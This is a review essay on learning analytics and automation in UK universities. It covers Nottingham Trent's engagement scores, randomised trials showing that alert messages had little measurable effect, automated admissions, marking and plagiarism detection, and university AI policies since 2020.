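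### How an engagement score works

Williamson's main British example is StREAM, a product of the company Solutionpath that Nottingham Trent University has used since 2014. The software turns traces of each student's activity into an engagement score that staff can see on a dashboard. When the score is low, the system emails the student's tutor, who then starts a conversation.

*Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), from TASO, an English charity that gathers evidence on what works in higher education, describes how the university calculates a rating for each student. The university uses seven sources: logins to the course website, visits to its learning rooms, attendance, online submissions, online resources, building access and library loans. Each day the software records a 1 for every source the student has used and a 0 for the rest. It multiplies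 these by weights, adds them up, combines several days and smooths the result into a rating from 1 to 5.

Because each source counts only once a day, a student who opens the course website for ten seconds scores the same 1 as a student who works there all evening. A student who spends a week at home reading a borrowed book scores nothing for it after the day of the loan. The alerts in TASO's trial were cruder still, because a single login could prevent one. The system raised an alert when a first-year student had left no trace in any of the seven sources for 10 days of term, or 14 days for students in later years.

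By then the tutor's role had shrunk too. The tutor still received the alert and could exempt a student, for example one on a study break, but a central team made the phone call. The university had set up this service during the first Covid-19 lockdown.

An invented example shows how often an alert might be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students will leave before the end of the year, and that the system flags 70 of them, along with 135 (15%) of the 900 who will stay. Only 70 of the 205 alerts are right, and 30 of the leavers are missed. The alerts could still help a tutor with little time, because only one in ten students overall will leave, but a tutor who treats every flagged student as a likely drop-out will be wrong about two times in three.

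How much these mistakes matter depends on what the university does with the alert. At Nottingham Trent the software makes a prediction and staff decide what to say, so a false alarm means an unnecessary phone call for the student. Other systems recommend something, such as an article, which the student can ignore. Williamson also describes "prescriptive analytics", in which the software chooses the material each student receives. If its estimate of a student's ability is too low, she may never see the harder work or know that she missed it. Williamson uses "automated management" for all these systems, which makes it easy to overlook how much the effects of a mistake differ.

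### What the scores may do to teaching

In *The datafication of teaching in Higher Education*, the editorial to their 2020 special issue, Williamson, Bayne and Shay warn of "pedagogic reductionism", in which only the learning that software can record comes to seem valuable. StREAM records an online quiz, for example, but not a seminar argument that changes a student's mind. The editors see a risk that lecturers will reshape their teaching to fit the software.

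The editors draw on a paper by Brown, which found that dashboards limit how lecturers see their students by directing attention to whatever is easy to count, such as engagement or the risk of dropping out. The editors concede that lecturers on large online courses see little of their students anyway. A dashboard may therefore help a lecturer with 400 students but distract one with 12.

Data can also change how teachers and students see themselves. Harrison, Davies and colleagues (2020) teach master's courses in education to experienced teachers. In *(Un)teaching the ‘datafied student subject’*, they examined this change through conversations about their own work, a method they call "conversation as methodology". They concluded that datafication shapes both what happens in class and people's sense of who they are, so their courses had to undo some of what their students had learned to value.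 Conversations like these can show how a problem feels to the people involved, but not how common it is. The problem also seems to have started in schools, before these students used any university software.

Profiles may also outlast a degree. In *The case of Canvas*, Marachi and Quill (2020) studied the development of Canvas, a system that thousands of universities use to run courses. They examined links with other companies' software, security weaknesses, the use of data for prediction, and how data pass between school, university and work. They concluded that universities are ill-equipped to protect students and staff from companies that harvest or exploit their data. A newsletter from the American research centre NEPC (2021) gives some of their examples of what such systems may collect, including personal stories in assignments and the fingerprints that students use to log in. But their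 conclusion about weak protection doesn't establish that anyone has been harmed, for example by losing a place or a job because of an old record.

A more everyday British example of a profile affecting how staff treat a student comes from Abertay University, where the response to an absence can depend on the student's immigration status. According to Jisc, a student who is nervous about returning after an absence can meet a student success officer, who then goes with them to the first class. For international students, an alert goes to a compliance officer, who reminds them of their responsibilities, because the Home Office requires a policy on their attendance.

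Elsewhere in the issue, Prinsloo describes companies and governments from richer countries extending their data systems into education in the Global South. He calls this "data colonialism", because outsiders gain the power to define a good student or an effective teacher. Kwet and Prinsloo criticise the "smart campus", where sensors and networks follow people's movements, and want to ban several forms of this monitoring. Williamson gives the example of the University of Northampton, whose campus technology can track where students are and which software they are using.

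### Evidence on whether alerts help

Researchers who build these systems know the objections to them. *The datafication of higher education* (Gasevic and Selwyn, 2020), written for the special issue, is a dialogue based on six months of emails between Dragan Gasevic, a data scientist who helped to found learning analytics as a field, and Neil Selwyn, a long-time critic of educational technology. They discuss whether data represent students fairly, reduce learning to what is measurable and cause injustice, and they find some common ground. Williamson doesn't treat the whole field as an opponent either, and he criticises commercial products more harshly than academic research.

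Students consulted by QAA Scotland wanted universities to use learning analytics to find and support those who were struggling. They also worried that universities would use the data for other purposes.

Nottingham Trent has reported better retention and better relationships between staff and students, and found that engagement predicted success more accurately than a student's background did. Foster and Siddle report in *The effectiveness of learning analytics for identifying at-risk students in higher education* that the odds of an alert were 43% higher for students from groups from which universities are trying to recruit more students. They regard this as an advantage because the university can support disadvantaged students without selecting them by background. But these students probably also receive more of the false alarms. Foster has led the university's work on learning analytics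 since 2013, so the paper is partly a developer's assessment of his own system.

An accurate alert is useful only if the response to it helps. TASO's *Learning analytics* describes a review which found that such responses could work, but that their success depended heavily on context and design, and that there was little British evidence. TASO therefore commissioned randomised trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam. TASO's *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) reports the Sheffield Hallam results. TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) reports three more trials, which tested messages directing students to support services.

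| University | Students | What the trial compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Trent | 2,207 with alerts | Automatic phone call or an email offering one | Average engagement of 1.77 and 1.78 out of 5 |
| Sheffield Hallam | 514 flagged | Email, text and phone call or email alone | 58% of engagement ratings at the worst level in both groups |
| East Anglia | 3,631, of whom 1,213 flagged | Short email or long email | No measurable difference in attendance |
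| Northumbria | 13,122 | Email or no email | No measurable difference in students seeking support |
| Staffordshire | 2,277, of whom 660 flagged | App notification or none | No measurable difference in attendance or logins |

At Nottingham Trent, 41% of students answered when the university phoned them automatically, while 3% of those who received the email took a call. Even so, engagement over the next 10 days was almost the same in both groups. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the evaluators estimated the gain from automatic calls at 0.02 points, with a margin of error that rules out a gain of a tenth of a point or more. In both groups, 41% of students triggered another alert that term.

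These two trials cannot show whether alerts are better than nothing, because every flagged student received at least an email. They also measured success mainly with the engagement data that had triggered the alerts. If a call persuaded a student not to leave but she logged in no more often, the main results would not show it. Only five of the Sheffield Hallam students withdrew during the term, too few for a useful comparison. The calls may have had some value, since only 6% of students in an earlier Sheffield Hallam pilot, which involved 228 students, said the call was not useful at all. In Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*, the trial team stands by the results but advises universities against rushing to cancel their phone services.

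The Northumbria and Staffordshire trials are a stronger test because some students received no message. Northumbria used a wellbeing survey and a prediction of who would drop out to identify 3,093 students as at risk, but only 261 were identified by both. Relying on the prediction alone would therefore have missed most of the students with low wellbeing. At Staffordshire, a data error stopped some students from getting their second notification, so the trial may understate the effect. Many students there liked the messages, but a staff member recalled an angry student asking, "Why are you, you know, watching me?"

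Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do* contrasts nudge emails with more personal support, such as one-to-one coaching and gym and art sessions. The title oversimplifies, because phone calls made by people at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam worked no better than emails.

The results also bear on "machine behaviourism", a term that Jeremy Knox, Williamson and Bayne used in 2020 for the combination of machine learning with techniques from behavioural psychology. They feared that software would steer students towards goals that others had set, at the expense of students' own choices. The messages in these trials hardly steered anyone. The fear may still be justified for a platform that selects every exercise, which could have much more influence. For simple nudges, critics can use the trials to argue instead that it is hard to justify monitoring thousands of students to send messages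 that don't work. TASO advises universities to weigh the cost of these systems, although staff on its projects also valued them for bringing scattered records together.

### Admissions, marking and plagiarism

Williamson argues in *The Automatic University* that data systems move judgement from educators towards data analysts, administrators, companies and sometimes the software itself. The risk is most obvious in admissions. In the 1980s a London medical school helped select applicants with a program that discriminated against women and people with "non-European" names. Newer systems learn from past decisions, so they can repeat the prejudices of earlier selectors. This is a good reason not to copy past decisions, but it doesn't show that human selectors are fairer. Williamson also found that much of the interest in automated admissions was in the United States, not Britain.

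Developers train automated marking software to imitate human judgement, using essays that people have already marked. Supporters say that this saves time and reduces bias. Critics reply that the software builds in somebody's view of good writing, and that it gives high marks to well-structured gibberish. The complaint about gibberish is less convincing now that AI models can write competent essays themselves, but whose standards the software applies is still an open question.

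Plagiarism detection was already routine in 2020. Turnitin, the best-known service, compared each assignment with more than 600 million student papers, as well as web pages and published works, and gave it a similarity score. Williamson calls this the first stage of assessment for many students. He cites studies in which the software flagged innocent students' work and missed clear copying, and he reports the criticism that students learn to write to satisfy the algorithm. A similarity score is only evidence, and staff can check the matching passages before accusing anyone, but busy staff may treat the score as proof.

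Williamson's low estimate of the risk to academic jobs drew on a 2019 figure of 20% from the Office for National Statistics. But he expected that staff would need new skills to work alongside software, and that some could lose tasks that had required their expertise. By contrast, an evaluation of a student mental health project, described in UKAuthority's *Project shows that analytics and dashboard can support students’ mental health*, found that analytics could make experts' decisions more effective but could not replace them.

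UCU Scotland produced the recommendations at the end of *The Automatic University* by adding to and amending an earlier draft by Williamson. The union recommends a joint task group with the Scottish Government and formal consultation with unions before universities automate work. It also recommends that recording a lecture should require the lecturer's consent, partly because universities could use recordings during strikes. These are a union's bargaining aims, and a reader can accept Williamson's analysis without supporting them.

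### AI in universities since 2020

Williamson published *The Automatic University* more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The AI assistants he described came mostly from universities and their suppliers. Georgia Tech had an automated teaching assistant, Jill Watson, that answered questions on an online computing course, and Lancaster University was building a "digital friend and companion" on Amazon's technology. But students later found their own assistants. Carden and Freeman, in the 2025 essay collection *AI and the Future of Universities*, cite a survey in which 92% of undergraduates used AI in some way and 88% used it for assessments.

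This has made plagiarism detection harder, because a generated essay need not match anything in a database. Tom Smith, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, writes in *AI has moved into universities’ engine room* that universities now increasingly use tools that try to detect AI writing. The closest forerunner in Williamson's review is a Turnitin service that compared an assignment with the student's earlier work to detect a paid ghostwriter. Smith also worries that lecturers will become supervisors of automated marking, a concern similar to one Williamson raised in 2020.

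Some supporters of AI now expect more job losses than Williamson was willing to predict. In the same 2025 collection, Ant Bagshaw accepts that AI may mean "fewer jobs" in university administration. He argues that the change would be painful but worthwhile, because universities could spend the savings on more useful roles.

University rules on AI give some support to Williamson's concern about monitoring. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) covers 96 of the 163 institutions searched on a single day in February 2026. The other two-fifths had no policy that the public could find, though some may have had internal ones. Many of the published policies "use the language of education while operating as compliance instruments", according to Times Higher Education's *University AI policies ‘promise support but deliver surveillance’* (2026).

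But a policy on students' use of AI reveals little about the university's own use. Smith describes software that screens applicants, schedules classes and labels students as low, medium or high risk, often with no one clearly responsible for it. He offers no figures, and he doubts that most vice-chancellors could produce a list of the AI systems their universities rely on. He wants each university to keep such a list, recording which decisions each system affects, whose data it uses and who is responsible for it.
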